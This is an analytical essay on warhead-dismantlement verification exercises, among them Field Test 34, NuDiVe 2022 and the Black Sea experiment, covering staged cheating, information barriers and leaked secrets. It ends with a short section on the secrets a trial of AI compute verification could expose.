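The 2011 American and British exercise was more realistic in several ways. The two countries spent 18 months preparing and negotiating, then dismantled a detailed mock-up of a nuclear device at Burghfield. The explosives were simulated, but the fissile material (material that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction) was real. The United States played a fictional country called Tachonia, and Britain played one called Avalonia (Hauck and Russell, 2016, *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise*).

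The teams surrounded the dismantlement area with cameras, seals, tamper-indicating panels and radiation detectors, an arrangement they called a "room within a room". They also carried out authentication procedures, which the UK–Norway teams had only assumed, and an argument began at this step.

The American inspectors did not expect to have to justify their checks or explain why they wanted to accept or reject a piece of equipment. The British hosts expected an equal say, partly because badly handled authentication could lead the inspectors to reject a genuine dismantlement. According to Hauck and Russell, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, the inspectors found the hosts' questions "intrusive and controlling", and when the inspectors refused to answer, the hosts began to doubt that they sincerely wanted to cooperate.

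Both sides had a reasonable case. A host that helps authenticate the equipment learns how the inspectors look for tampering, which could help it avoid detection, but a host that stays out risks a false accusation based on a process it could not observe. The dispute arose even though the two countries were close allies with a legal right to share nuclear secrets and no real treaty at stake, and rivals would probably find it harder to settle.

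Relations had suffered in these exercises before. During negotiations for the 2002 visit to Burghfield, minor issues grew into disagreement and mistrust before the teams began to compromise. So a willing host does not remove every source of friction. A trial can still reveal a conflict of interest if the organisers make the players perform the step that causes it. The UK–Norway exercise of 2009 could not have revealed the dispute over authentication, because its players skipped that step.

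### When the inspectors declined to confirm

A more recent exercise ended without the inspectors' approval, although nobody had planned for this. France and Germany organised the Nuclear Disarmament Verification exercise, or NuDiVe, at a research centre in Jülich, Germany, in April 2022. Experts from 11 countries played inspectors and staff from the fictional nuclear-armed state of Ipindovia. *Documentation of the NuDiVe 2022 exercise* includes the independent evaluation by Duckworth, Akiyama and colleagues alongside the organisers' account.

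The design included many of the usual forms of help. The host's staff carried out the inspection procedures at the inspectors' request, because security rules prevented the inspectors from doing so. A surrogate source imitated about 50 grams of plutonium. The scenario assumed that earlier inspections had gone well, so some trust existed, and the cameras, a radiation portal and some seals were already in place. Detailed guides described each step.

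The procedures required the host to seal the container of nuclear material immediately after the simulated dismantlement, in the same room. Host staff mistakenly thought they needed equipment in another room and suggested moving the container there. The inspectors present agreed without asking their team leader.

The container was therefore unsealed in a room that nobody had checked for radioactive material or hidden exits. For part of the time, only one inspector was watching. One of the two cameras covering the room failed for a few minutes. The electronic seal's terminal also had problems, and the host's technical staff brought in a replacement that nobody had declared authenticated.

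The hosts were confident that nobody could have removed any material, but after reviewing the video, the inspectors were not. A host had leaned over the open container, and nobody had checked the cart under the container. The inspectors would not rely completely on their colleagues' observations, since those colleagues might have been distracted, coerced or bribed. They declined to confirm that the dismantlement had involved no diversion.

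This was a sensible decision. The inspectors did not accuse the host of cheating, but they recognised that their evidence no longer ruled it out. It also shows a limit of calculations that allow only an alarm or a clean report, since a government also needs a policy for inconclusive inspections. A host can escape detection by causing confusion if the government treats these inspections as clean, but treating them as violations will punish honest mistakes.

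The evaluators thought the hosts seemed surprised by the outcome and the organisers seemed "concerned and disappointed". The evaluators wanted participants to follow the procedures more strictly, and suggested a controller who could intervene when something went wrong. The organisers agreed that this might have prevented some incidents and made the inspection "a full success".

A controller could be useful for training. The pandemic had kept the teams from meeting in advance, and some participants were new to verification, so better-prepared teams would probably make fewer mistakes. But if a controller had told the hosts to put the container back, the exercise would not have shown whether the inspectors would withhold approval from a friendly host. A real inspection would have no controller, so the two teams would have to deal with such a mistake themselves.

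### Trust and confidence

After the exercises of 2008 to 2010, the UK–Norway organisers asked what "high confidence" meant for inspectors when the host controlled so much of the information, and how to measure it. To study this, they worked with King's College London on a series of exercises for students, which began in Norway in 2013.

The researchers distinguished confidence, a judgement based on evidence, from trust, a positive expectation about the other side's motives and intentions. A state may trust its partner completely but have little ability to detect a change in the partner's behaviour, or distrust it deeply but be sure of catching any violation.

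*The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) describes the design of six exercises held by April 2015 with students from Egypt, Germany, Russia, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. The students attended lectures on warhead verification and received detailed background material and a briefing on the rules, so that confusion about the game would not affect the results. The researchers controlled the technical information, which should affect confidence, and the human factors, which should affect trust, and observed how each influenced the inspectors' assessment. They collected data through questionnaires, interviews, focus groups, observation and feedback during play.

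This addresses a weakness of the comparison between 2009 and 2010, in which almost everything changed at once. But the King's method was mainly exploratory. Allen, Bowen and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring the Role of Trust in Verifying Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement*, describe the data from the six simulations as qualitative. Such data can show how inspectors come to trust a host and how that trust affects their reasoning, but are less suited to estimating how much a friendly host adds to an inspector's confidence. Students may also react differently from professional inspectors. Bowen, Elbahtimy and colleagues develop the project's findings at book length in *Trust in Nuclear Disarmament Verification*.

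The two governments warned in their 2015 paper that familiarity between hosts and inspectors may lead one side to mistake its trust in the other for confidence in the process. They had not measured this effect, because the analysis of the student data was still under way. They concluded that verification must be able to produce high confidence whatever the level of trust. The paper also lists a host's active efforts to help among the things that had tended to raise inspectors' confidence during the Initiative's exercises.

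In the 2009 exercise, the inspectors praised the host's cooperation and reported both high confidence and serious gaps in their evidence. This is consistent with the warning but does not prove that good relations caused the confidence. A direct test would give two groups of inspectors the same evidence, vary only how friendly the host was, and compare how confident each group became.

### What the organisers wrote

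The organisers of these exercises can fairly answer much of this criticism, because they set out to develop procedures and understand each other's problems, and did not claim to measure the chance of catching a cheat. In 2010 they defined success as fully exploring how security affects an inspection, so an unhappy inspection team was an acceptable result. Their reports also state many of the limits described here.

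The British and Norwegian report on the 2009 exercise supports this reply, because it makes clear that the two countries did not have a working verification system. It records that nobody authenticated the equipment and that the measurements could not identify the bomb. Its conclusions repeat that the initialisation problem is unsolved, and the report states that the information barrier alone could not assure inspectors that the host had not cheated.

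Shorter accounts of the 2010 exercise are less reliable. The paper on the exercise states that possible diversion routes "could not be identified". The slides presented in Vienna say instead that the routes "were not fully explored", which suggests that the inspectors had begun exploring them. The slides do report the inspectors' low confidence. The 2015 working paper restores the stronger wording in its main text, but its opening summary mentions neither the routes nor the low confidence. The summary says only that the exercise demonstrated the importance of security and safety requirements for developing verification methods.

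The American and British report makes the events it describes sound better than they were. It describes the argument over authentication as a "conflict inherent" in the two sides' needs and doesn't mention the suspicion the argument caused. It calls the 2006 Pantex exercise "an unqualified success", although a key conclusion was that the hosts could not have given the same access without sharing classified information. Its general lessons acknowledge difficult legal, technical and secrecy problems, but still describe warhead verification as technically "feasible". The preface to the NuDiVe documentation refers to the exercise's "successful conclusion", while a later chapter discusses what made the inspection fail.

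These statements could all be true, because an exercise can succeed as research even if the inspection inside it fails. But an official who reads only the summary may miss the difference. In warhead verification, experience is unlikely to correct that mistake soon. According to *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, a project of the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, no treaty has yet provided for verifying warheads, so negotiators have no record of real inspections to compare with the exercises.

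## What happened when cheating was built into the test

Four decades before the UK–Norway exercises, the United States ran a warhead trial in which the host cheated. The trial, Field Test 34, lasted from 21 June to 20 October 1967. It was the culmination of Project Cloud Gap, which the Defense Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency set up in 1963 to find out whether possible arms control measures were technically feasible, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Project CLOUD GAP*.

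The United States ran the test to learn what carrying out an offer it had made to the Soviet Union would involve. It had proposed to move 60,000 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium to peaceful uses if the Soviet Union moved 40,000. The Soviet side objected that this was not disarmament, so in 1965 the United States added that both countries should obtain the material by destroying nuclear weapons in front of inspectors. According to the test's summary report, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969), the main worry was how much Soviet inspectors would learn about American weapon design. The agency also wanted to know whether inspectors would be convinced that the weapons were real.

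### Forty weapons and thirty-two fakes

The test followed weapons through four working plants owned by the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which produced American nuclear weapons. Pantex in Texas took the weapons apart and burned the explosives, Rocky Flats in Colorado recovered the plutonium, Oak Ridge in Tennessee recovered the uranium, and Paducah in Kentucky disposed of most of the rest. According to the AEC memo *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1967), written a month after the fieldwork ended, the agency's staff had expected the test to be of doubtful value.

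The AEC nevertheless supplied 40 real weapons due for retirement. The organisers added 32 fakes, made from training weapons and conventional munitions, and divided everything into four identical batches, each with ten real weapons and eight fakes.

The 26 inspectors were military officers, one of them retired, with some background in nuclear weapons or chemistry. They received ten days of training. The people running the test held some of their training sessions separately, because they knew about the fakes and could not discuss them in front of the inspectors. The inspectors worked in teams of two or four. Some teams could only weigh a weapon and measure its exterior, while others could use radiation instruments or study X-ray plates. No team watched the disassembly.

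Inspectors had to call a weapon real unless they could give a reason for calling it fake. Of the four types of fake, the organisers expected three to fail at successively higher levels of access and designed the fourth to pass at every level. The table shows the results, along with the number of classified facts that each level exposed over the whole process.

| Access to the weapon | Real weapons judged correctly | Fakes judged correctly | Classified items exposed | Share of those items that inspectors recorded |
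|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside only | 85% | 3% | 34 | 52% |
| Also open access doors and Geiger counters | 90% | 40% | 41 | 51% |
| Also photographs and more advanced radiation instruments | 92% | 53% | 60 | 61% |
| Also X-ray plates | 95% | 62% | 112 | 61% |

At the lowest level of access, the detection probability was 3% and the false alarm rate was 15%, so a team was more likely to reject a real weapon than a fake one. These teams were right about 48% of the time. If they had called every object real without looking, they would have been right 56% of the time. A government that initially saw a 20% chance of cheating would have raised its estimate to about 22% after a clean report from these teams, but lowered it to about 9% after one from teams that had seen X-rays.

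More access helped, but no team identified all 18 objects in a batch. Scores ranged from seven to 17. Teams of four were right 73% of the time and pairs 63%. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency treated team size as unimportant, but the test had too few teams to rule out a benefit from larger ones.

The detection figures also depend heavily on the fakes. The organisers designed the fakes expecting inspectors to catch none at the lowest level of access, then 25%, 50% and 75% as access increased. The results roughly followed that pattern, so the 62% figure applies to this particular mixture of fakes.

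The summary report gives no confidence ratings for the field inspectors, but it describes many calls at the lowest level as "mostly guesses". It also found that inspectors sometimes gave questionable reasons for rejecting real weapons.

After the fieldwork, five teams of three specialists from AEC laboratories judged the same types of weapon on paper, using the information available at each level. They also considered full access to the disassembly, a level that nobody had tested in the field. At that level they identified every weapon correctly, but some were only 99% convinced that the weapons would work at full strength, because an inspector might miss a small flaw that greatly weakened the explosion.

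With less access, the specialists mostly did worse than the officers. Given photographs and radiation instrument results, they spotted 23% of the fakes, compared with 53% for the officers in the field. *The 1969 ACDA Study on Warhead Development* (von Hippel, 1990) labels two sets of results from this paper exercise as those of ordinary inspectors and weapons experts. But both sets came from the specialists, who answered once using only the test data and once using their prior knowledge as well. Readers who rely on von Hippel's table will underestimate how well the field inspectors did.

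### Cheating in the laboratory

Inspectors also used the host's laboratories to check the uranium and plutonium recovered from the weapons. Plant staff secretly altered equipment or materials so that some analyses would give wrong results. They interfered with 187 of the 504 operations, and the inspectors caught seven of these evasions, or just under 4%.

Most of these detections resulted from the host's mistakes. One team caught three evasions because some altered equipment malfunctioned and gave a reading that did not match what the inspectors could see. Another team caught one because a technician mentioned a change to the equipment within their hearing, not knowing that the change mattered.

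The inspectors' skill at routine analysis did little to protect them from cheating. They performed one of the main techniques as well as the laboratory's own technicians, but on equipment that the host had altered. At the end of the test, three professional scientists repeated the uranium analysis. They worked more slowly and listed ways the host might be cheating, but caught none of the 12 evasions.

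The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency called a 4% detection rate "a substantial risk for the evader", but also concluded that a host could easily evade inspectors in a laboratory it controlled. The second conclusion is better supported. A host that had to cheat on dozens of samples would face an overall risk of detection above 4%, but only if it kept making the same mistakes. The agency also considered the evasions it had tested relatively unsophisticated.

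Most of the uranium evasions tried to overstate the content by about 2%. Specialists agreed afterwards that a host could probably reach 5% before skilled analysts noticed. If the Soviet Union had overstated its 40,000 kilograms by 5%, it would have kept back about 1,900 kilograms, enough for dozens of weapons. The agency therefore recommended that inspectors completely control the laboratory and its equipment.

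Weighing provided no useful backup. Inspectors compared the weight of each batch of weapons with the weight of everything that came out, and one team's totals differed by 800 pounds. The causes included unreliable scales, losses during smelting and errors in arithmetic. The discrepancy was only about 3% of a batch's weight, but it equaled 93% of the weight of the nuclear material recovered from a batch. Nearly all of that material could therefore have gone missing without producing a larger discrepancy.

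### What it took to convince an inspector

AEC specialists attended every inspection to record the classified information on view. As the table shows, the amount grew with access, and X-ray plates caused the largest increase. Inspectors recorded 56% of it on average and did not always recognise that it was classified. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency attributed the shortfall to the inspectors' limited skills, so Soviet weapons specialists might have collected more.

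The plants had not tried to hide anything, because the agency wanted to find out what an inspection would expose. The agency estimated that a purpose-built facility could protect much more by using general-purpose tools, masking revealing features on the outside of weapons and blending the uranium from different weapons. The number of exposed items would fall from 34 to one at the lowest level of access, and from 60 to five with the more advanced radiation instruments, but X-rays would still reveal 59.

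A panel of anonymous experts also scored how valuable the information would be to a foreign country. On their scale, the external features of a weapon averaged about 9 points, X-ray plates 97 and full access to the disassembly 445. The last average is high partly because some experts gave extreme scores. Full access was also the only level at which anyone identified every weapon correctly.

The agency concluded that inspectors would need complete access to the destruction process to be reasonably certain that the weapons were real. Convincing them therefore seemed to require revealing some of the weapons' design. The planners had expected this, and the results supported them for the methods they tried. Aftergood, in *Once Upon a Time the US Led the World*, points out that the final report also noted ways to reduce the weaknesses it found. The report did include ways to reduce the exposure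 of secrets, but the main remedy for the inspectors' poor judgement was more access, which would expose more secrets.

The test could not show that every method has this problem. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads*, American officials came to see secure verification by these methods as difficult and possibly impossible, but researchers have since proposed new approaches. The information barrier is one attempt to avoid disclosing classified information.

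### What the staged cheating could and could not measure

If all 72 objects had been real and nobody had altered the laboratory equipment, nobody would have discovered that inspectors with the lowest level of access would accept 97% of the fakes. Those inspectors would have judged 85% of the weapons correctly, and the agency could still have reported, as it did, that the methods were mostly practicable and the inspectors adequately trained.

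The fakes also let the organisers measure the value of each increase in access. Allowing inspectors to look through open access doors and use a Geiger counter raised the share of fakes caught from 3% to 40%, but also exposed seven more classified items across the whole process. Negotiators could use figures like these to decide which forms of access to ask for.

However, the inspectors and evaders worked for the same government. The inspectors' training included a refresher on American weapon design, so they had some idea of what a real weapon should look like. Soviet inspectors might have known less about American weapons but brought better specialists, so it is hard to say who would have done better. The organisers also ruled out deliberate harassment, which a real host might use to distract or rush inspectors.

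Some features of the test probably made the fakes easier to spot. Fakes made up 44% of the objects, and inspectors had to judge each object as real or fake, so they had good reason to stay alert. Under a real agreement, inspectors might examine hundreds of real weapons before they saw a fake. The batches were also identical. One group spent an average of 26 minutes on each object in its first batch but only 16 on comparable work in its second, because the inspectors recognised the objects.

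An annex quoted by Cliff and colleagues acknowledges that using four plants introduced "some artificiality" of its own. All four were genuine weapons plants, and the inspectors correctly believed this, but that is no evidence that they would have recognised a sham facility. Von Hippel adds that the test included no special procedure for checking a warhead's type. Even an inspector who was certain that a weapon was real might not have known whether it was the model the host had promised to destroy.

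The organisers hid nothing at undeclared sites, so the test produced no estimate of coverage.

### Searching for a hidden event

The organisation preparing to verify the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty held large field exercises in Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014. A separate team designed a scenario for each exercise and kept it secret from the inspectors, who had to work out whether a suspicious event had been a nuclear explosion. The treaty has not entered into force, so no state can yet request a real inspection. Such an inspection could cover up to 1,000 square kilometres.

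Searching an area is harder in one respect than judging a weapon the host has placed on a table, because inspectors must first decide where to look. The secrecy of the scenario also matters, because if inspectors knew that the organisers had prepared evidence in one valley, finding it would prove little about their ability to search the others.

An exercise doesn't include a real nuclear explosion, so the scenario team has to imitate the evidence that one would leave. The inspectors can find only the traces that the team thought to include. They also start with an area to search, whereas in real use another part of the verification system would first have to detect and locate the event.

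An exercise built around one scenario can show only whether a particular team solved a particular case. Field Test 34 tested much narrower questions many times, so it could produce detection rates.

### A host that learns

In all these exercises, the organisers planned the violations in advance. An adaptive adversary changes its methods in response to what the inspectors do. If they catch one form of cheating, it fixes the mistake that gave it away or tries something else.

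Staff and managers adapted during the laboratory part of Field Test 34, although the organisers had not set out to study adaptation. After the faulty equipment exposed three evasions, staff corrected the fault, and later evasions of the same kind succeeded. Managers responded to the technician's careless remark by explaining the operation more fully to laboratory staff, and nobody made a similar slip again.

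The first group of inspectors caught six laboratory evasions. The second group, which started four weeks later, caught one, and the final team of scientists caught none. The scientists faced only twelve evasions, too few to rule out a detection probability of about 20%, but they were the best-qualified analysts and should have had the best chance. The overall detection rate of 4% therefore combines an early period, when the host was still making mistakes, with a later one, when it made very few. A host that had already practised would probably be caught less often.

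The organisers did not adapt the fake weapons in the same way, since every batch contained the same four types. A real host would have relied on the one type that passed and stopped using any that inspectors had identified.

Inspectors can learn too. With practice, the officers in Field Test 34 worked faster and recorded more classified information. If they had also learned why they missed particular fakes, they might have caught more in later batches. A test that allows only the host to adapt could therefore underestimate how well an experienced inspectorate would perform.

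However, proving a violation may require inspectors to reveal how they detected it. In Field Test 34, a team that called a weapon fake had to give its reasons. Under a real agreement, a host accused of cheating would demand the same, and other governments would want to see the evidence before supporting the accusation. That explanation would also show the host what to change to avoid detection next time.

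## How trials expose secrets on both sides

Inspectors can reveal their methods by explaining an accusation or by practising in front of the host. The host reveals its own secrets whenever it allows enough access to make the practice realistic. In Field Test 34, the level of access that caught the most fakes also exposed the most classified information.

### The price of access

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this trade-off is the main reason states seldom agree to limit their weapons. Arming is expensive, so two rivals should both prefer a deal that settles their disputes the same way at lower cost. Coe and Vaynman think fear of secret cheating only partly explains why rivals don't make such deals, because a state could prove its compliance by letting the other side look. It often refuses because a visit that confirms a base holds no banned weapons can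 also help the visitors plan an attack on it.

In their model, one state may try to arm secretly while another watches. In each period, the attempt has a chance λ of succeeding, and the watching state has a chance τ of detecting an attempt that fails. S is the value the deal saves by avoiding conflict or an arms race. G is how much better off the cheat would be after arming successfully than after being punished, and k is the cost of trying. Leaving out the model's discount for delayed rewards, a deal without inspections can hold only if:

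[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

The left side is the most the cheat can expect to lose, because S is the largest reward the deal can offer for compliance and the bracket is the chance that cheating is discovered. The model assumes that successful arming becomes known immediately. The right side is what the cheat expects to gain.

Suppose λ is 10%, S is 10, G is 50 and k is 1. The expected gain from cheating is 4, so cheating must be discovered at least 40% of the time, which requires τ to be at least a third. If satellites and spies would notice only one failed attempt in ten, τ is 10% and the deal fails.

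Inspectors could raise τ, but what they learn must not give their government so large a military advantage that it would rather break the deal and exploit that knowledge. If no level of access raises τ enough while keeping this advantage small enough, the two states cannot make a deal that would leave both better off.

Coe and Vaynman find this problem in three periods that account for almost 40% of the world's arming in the past two centuries. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them to be sure that Germany remained weaker. The most successful agreement of the time limited only large warships, which governments could count through espionage. In the 1990s, Iraq obstructed inspectors because it expected the United States to use their findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. If Coe and Vaynman are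 right that Iraq had no violations to hide, a host's refusal to grant access is weak evidence that it is cheating.

The trade-off is not always severe. During the Cold War, the superpowers accepted inspections in the rare cases where they judged the risk to be mild. Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics. In her later book, summarised in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, Vaynman also argues that political uncertainty, such as a change of leadership, can make arms control possible.

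The model concerns agreements, but it suggests that a trial held before any agreement is a worse deal for the host. Under a treaty, the host gets something in exchange for its secrets, including limits on its rival and usually the right to inspect that rival. The treaty can also restrict what inspectors do with the information. A host that reveals the same things in a trial has none of these benefits yet, and it cannot take the information back if the talks fail.

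A careful host will therefore show only objects whose secrets it could accept losing. This helps explain why trials rely so heavily on surrogates, and why the United States held its most revealing warhead trials alone or with Britain. But unlike a state facing a treaty inspection, the host can choose the object, the place and the date. The Soviet Union chose all three in 1989, when it let foreigners measure a real warhead.

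### The warhead on the *Slava*

The Soviet Union wanted limits on nuclear-armed cruise missiles launched from ships. The United States, which was ahead in deploying them, argued that nobody could verify such limits. The Soviet government challenged that argument by inviting the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American environmental group, to help detect a warhead on the cruiser *Slava* (Fetter and von Hippel, 1990, *The Black Sea Experiment*).

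People responsible for warheads in both countries opposed the Black Sea experiment. In *Black Sea Experiment Only a Start* (Cochran, 1989), the physicist who led the American team recalls that the team heard two concerns at a State Department briefing the month before. Similar Soviet visits to American ships would challenge the US Navy's policy of neither confirming nor denying that a ship carried nuclear weapons, and they might reveal details of American warhead design. The head of a Soviet weapons laboratory also objected strenuously, but Mikhail Gorbachev reportedly overruled him.

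On 5 July 1989, the *Slava* lay at anchor off Yalta with a nuclear-armed missile in only one of its 16 launch tubes. The Americans placed a germanium detector on that tube, about 70 centimetres from the centre of the warhead. The detector sorts gamma rays by energy. Each radioactive isotope emits gamma rays at characteristic energies, so the spectrum shows which materials are present.

The hosts limited recording to ten minutes, and a KGB officer stood over the team to enforce the limit. In *The Black Sea Experiment* (2011), Cochran admits that he and a colleague got round it by adding set-up and calibration periods before the "official" count. They collected about 24 minutes of data. The officer evidently did not recognise that the detector was already recording during those periods.

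*Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead* (Fetter, Cochran and colleagues, 1990) reports that the detector registered about 393 gamma rays a second on the loaded tube, 36 on the empty tube beside it and 11 on the open deck. The spectrum clearly showed uranium-235 and plutonium-239, the main ingredients of nuclear weapons, which was all an inspector needed to know.

The gamma-ray measurement also revealed more than an inspector needed to know. Traces of uranium-232, which forms in reactors, showed that the Soviet Union had enriched recycled reactor fuel for its weapons. The team could estimate the purity of the uranium and the plutonium. The detector also picked up gamma rays so weak that about a millimetre of lead would have stopped most of them, which meant there was almost no heavy metal between the uranium-235 and the detector. This surprised the Americans, whose simplified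 warhead models had led them to expect a strong signal from uranium-238 instead.

The team then tested whether the spectrum revealed the warhead's design. They built mathematical models and adjusted the thickness of each layer until the predicted radiation matched the measurements. Many combinations fitted. The plutonium could have weighed from 3 to 6 kilograms, for example, and the explosive could have been 3 to 10 centimetres thick. They concluded that such measurements could not reveal sensitive design details if inspectors used only a few positions and counted for less than an hour.

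Even this analysis narrowed the possibilities. The team could not match the data with a model in which uranium directly surrounded the plutonium, but could easily match them with one in which the plutonium sat inside lighter material.

Russian weapons laboratories later disputed the team's conclusion. Cochran writes that scientists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory started with a library of American warhead designs and looked for the parameters that best fitted the Soviet spectrum. He was told that they identified a two-stage weapon using highly enriched uranium. In 1989 he had suggested that it might take a series of readings several centimetres apart to tell whether there were two stages. He thought the Livermore result was interesting but harmless to Soviet security, and added that Chinese scientists may have done a similar analysis.

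The Livermore finding is second-hand, and Cliff and colleagues report that most analysts believe the spectrum revealed no sensitive design information. But most analysts do not have a library of warhead designs. How much a measurement reveals depends on what its reader already knows, so a host cannot judge the risk by asking outside scientists what they can learn from it. The team also published the spectrum, so anyone with better knowledge or methods can analyse it again.

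The Americans gained the spectrum and a clue that Soviet warheads might be easier to detect than they had thought, because a decay product of uranium-232 emits energetic gamma rays. The Soviet government gained a public demonstration of its side of the argument, in front of three US congressmen and several reporters, but no access to an American ship. The Americans therefore learned more secrets than the Soviets did. Whether Moscow came out worse overall depends on how much the publicity mattered, and Cochran considered it more significant than the physics.

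### Information barriers

Fetter and colleagues suggested that special equipment could protect warhead designs by recording only a few narrow bands of energy. An information barrier goes further by hiding even those readings from the inspector. The version that Britain and Norway began developing in 2007 works roughly as follows:

1. The two sides agree on a property to check and a threshold. In this case, the property is the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240, which is higher in weapons-grade material.
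2. A detector outside the closed container measures the gamma rays.
3. Electronics inside the barrier calculate the ratio, which the host may consider secret.
4. The barrier compares the ratio with the threshold and displays only a pass or a fail.

A single pass reveals little about the secret ratio, but if inspectors could choose a new threshold each time, they could halve the range of possible values with every measurement. Ten answers would narrow it about a thousandfold. The threshold therefore has to stay fixed, or the host has to count how many different questions it has answered.

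The British and Norwegian developers were mainly studying how both sides could trust the same box. The host fears that it contains a hidden memory or transmitter that will pass the full spectrum to the inspectors. The inspectors fear that the host has altered it to show a pass no matter what is in the container. Each side could solve its own problem by building the box and keeping it under guard, but this would make the other side's problem worse. The inspectors can't take the box home afterwards to check it for tampering, because by then it may hold warhead secrets.

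Britain and Norway therefore designed the box together from standard commercial components. They also wrote its software in two ways to see which would be easier to authenticate. One version was in Ada, a high-level language that is easier for people to read but depends on another program, a compiler, to translate it for the machine. The other was in assembly code, which is close to the machine's own instructions.

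Random selection is another partial solution. Suppose the two sides build ten identical boxes, and the inspectors randomly choose one to use and another to take apart. A host that wants to cheat needs the box in use to be altered and the dismantled one to be intact. Its best strategy is to alter five, which gives it a 28% chance of success and a 50% chance of being caught. Random selection works only if the alteration is visible when the inspectors take the box apart, and if the host cannot tamper with the other box after they choose it.

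By 2015, the barrier could measure real plutonium. The UK-Norway Initiative tested it in 2012 at Dounreay in Scotland on samples of a few hundred grams. The developers then modified it to improve its accuracy and tested it again in 2014 on internationally recognised standards. These tests helped them estimate false positives and false negatives in a laboratory. The two governments still described it as a research tool and said several factors would make it hard to use in a real inspection.

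A barrier also makes a trial harder to learn from. When a box shows a fail, the warhead may be fake, the detector may be faulty or the software may contain an error. Engineers would normally check the raw data to find out, but the barrier is designed to prevent that. They can check the raw data from a surrogate, so surrogates are useful for finding faults, though they may not reveal faults that appear only with a real warhead.

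Some researchers want to avoid collecting secret information. The Federation of American Scientists describes a proposed "interactive proof system" that would confirm a warhead's structure and composition without revealing either. Its inventors claimed it should work in principle.

### What the inspectors give away

The Black Sea experiment also exposed the limits of detection equipment. Soviet scientists brought several instruments, and the Americans watched some of them fail. A large gamma-ray detector on a passing ship picked up the *Slava* but could not distinguish the warhead from the natural radioactivity of the ship's steel. Another instrument, left on shore, had reportedly located the warhead from 40 feet away when the ship was in port, but it detected nothing once the *Slava* was anchored at sea. Before the experiment, the director of the institute that built this second instrument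 had claimed radiation detectors could find warheads from kilometres away.

The most successful Soviet instrument was a neutron detector carried by helicopter, which sensed the warhead from up to 76 metres. Some months later, staff at the institute that developed it told Cochran that the Soviet Union had used these helicopters to spy on American ships, and showed him close-up photographs of American sailors. They said the equipment could count unshielded warheads on deck to within one, and could detect nuclear bombs below deck on an aircraft carrier but not count them. The demonstration was meant to support arms control, but it also showed the United States a tool used to spy on its ships and gave a good indication of the tool's range.

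A government that wanted to hide warheads could learn a lot from the published results. Fetter and colleagues calculated that their germanium detector could have identified the uranium and plutonium from no more than about 4 metres above the warhead, and that a layer of tungsten inside the launch tube would have hidden the warhead. The American and Soviet scientists agreed that their methods would have great difficulty detecting shielded warheads, warheads near a ship's reactor, and those without uranium-232 or plutonium-240.

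Publishing these weaknesses also helped inspectors. Fetter and colleagues pointed out that inspectors could find the tungsten by looking inside the tube or by shining gamma rays through it. Once inspectors can do this, a violator gains little from reading about the weakness. But the experiment offered no similar remedy for a warhead built without the isotopes that made the *Slava*'s warhead detectable. Publishing that weakness would help a future violator more than it helped inspectors, unless it prompted someone to develop a better method.

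The published accounts do not report anyone using these findings to hide a warhead, although the laboratory staff in Field Test 34 did learn from what the inspectors caught.

### The American and Chinese laboratories

Suspicion of leaks can end cooperation even if nobody shows that the joint work leaked anything. In the mid-1990s, the American nuclear weapons laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia began technical exchanges with Chinese counterparts on subjects such as verifying arms control and protecting nuclear material. In 1998 the two sides held a joint demonstration near Beijing of methods for guarding and tracking nuclear material.

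In May 1999, a committee of the US House of Representatives chaired by Christopher Cox released the public version of its report on Chinese espionage. The committee charged that China had stolen design information on America's most advanced nuclear warheads, including the W-88, which American submarines carry. It also criticised contacts between the two countries' laboratories. According to the committee, Chinese scientists would show that they already knew something about American work to draw out more, and some American scientists had given them useful information this way. The exchanges ended amid these charges.

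The Chinese government denied stealing anything and argued that information about the warheads was publicly available. In December 1999, scholars at Stanford University published an assessment of the Cox report. They found that the report had some important facts wrong and that the evidence did not support a number of its conclusions. Michael May, who edited the assessment, had expert knowledge of the subject, but as a former director of Livermore he was also connected to one of the laboratories being criticized.

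American intelligence agencies took a position between these in a damage assessment published in April 1999. They judged that China had obtained classified weapons information through espionage and that this had probably sped up its work, but they could not determine how much espionage had contributed compared with contacts between scientists, open publications and China's own research.

The committee placed the loss of the W-88 information between 1984 and 1992, before the verification exchanges began, which weakens the case against them. Its charge about conversations between scientists is harder to assess because the evidence is classified, but the risk it identifies is real. The people best qualified to design a warhead inspection often know how warheads work, so a skilled questioner can draw out secrets even in a meeting about harmless equipment. The visits went both ways, and American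 scientists also saw something of China's secretive weapons laboratories.

### What an AI trial could expose

A trial of AI verification would put commercial secrets at risk as well as military ones. Daley points out that a single cluster may run permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. An inspector checking the size of a training run might learn how quickly a state could mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are, and which sites support national security work. The table lists the main secrets at risk.

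| Secret | How a check could expose it |
|---|---|
| Model weights | Recomputation needs a copy of the model on a machine that the inspector trusts. |
| Training methods | Rerunning part of a training run needs its code and data, and network traffic can show how the developer divides the work between chips. |
| Customer data | The recorded requests include whatever users typed. |
| Cluster layout | Chip inventories, wiring and power readings can reveal capacity and weak points. |
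| Security weaknesses | Inspectors see how the site controls access, and their equipment may give attackers another way in. |
| The inspector's thresholds | The host sees which differences raise an alarm and which pass. |

Some of these leaks are gradual. Daley warns that a series of summary reports, each harmless on its own, could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. An analyst could combine them with satellite images, hiring records and publications to estimate when the laboratory's next model would be ready. Someone could also reanalyse the stored data years later with better tools, as with the *Slava* spectrum, so the host has to consider future methods as well as current ones.

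A cooperative pilot puts the inspector's secret thresholds at particular risk. The host may see which runs pass while engineers are setting the tolerance for recomputation. If it learns that the inspector accepts differences of up to 2%, it can try to design a violation that stays at 1.9%.

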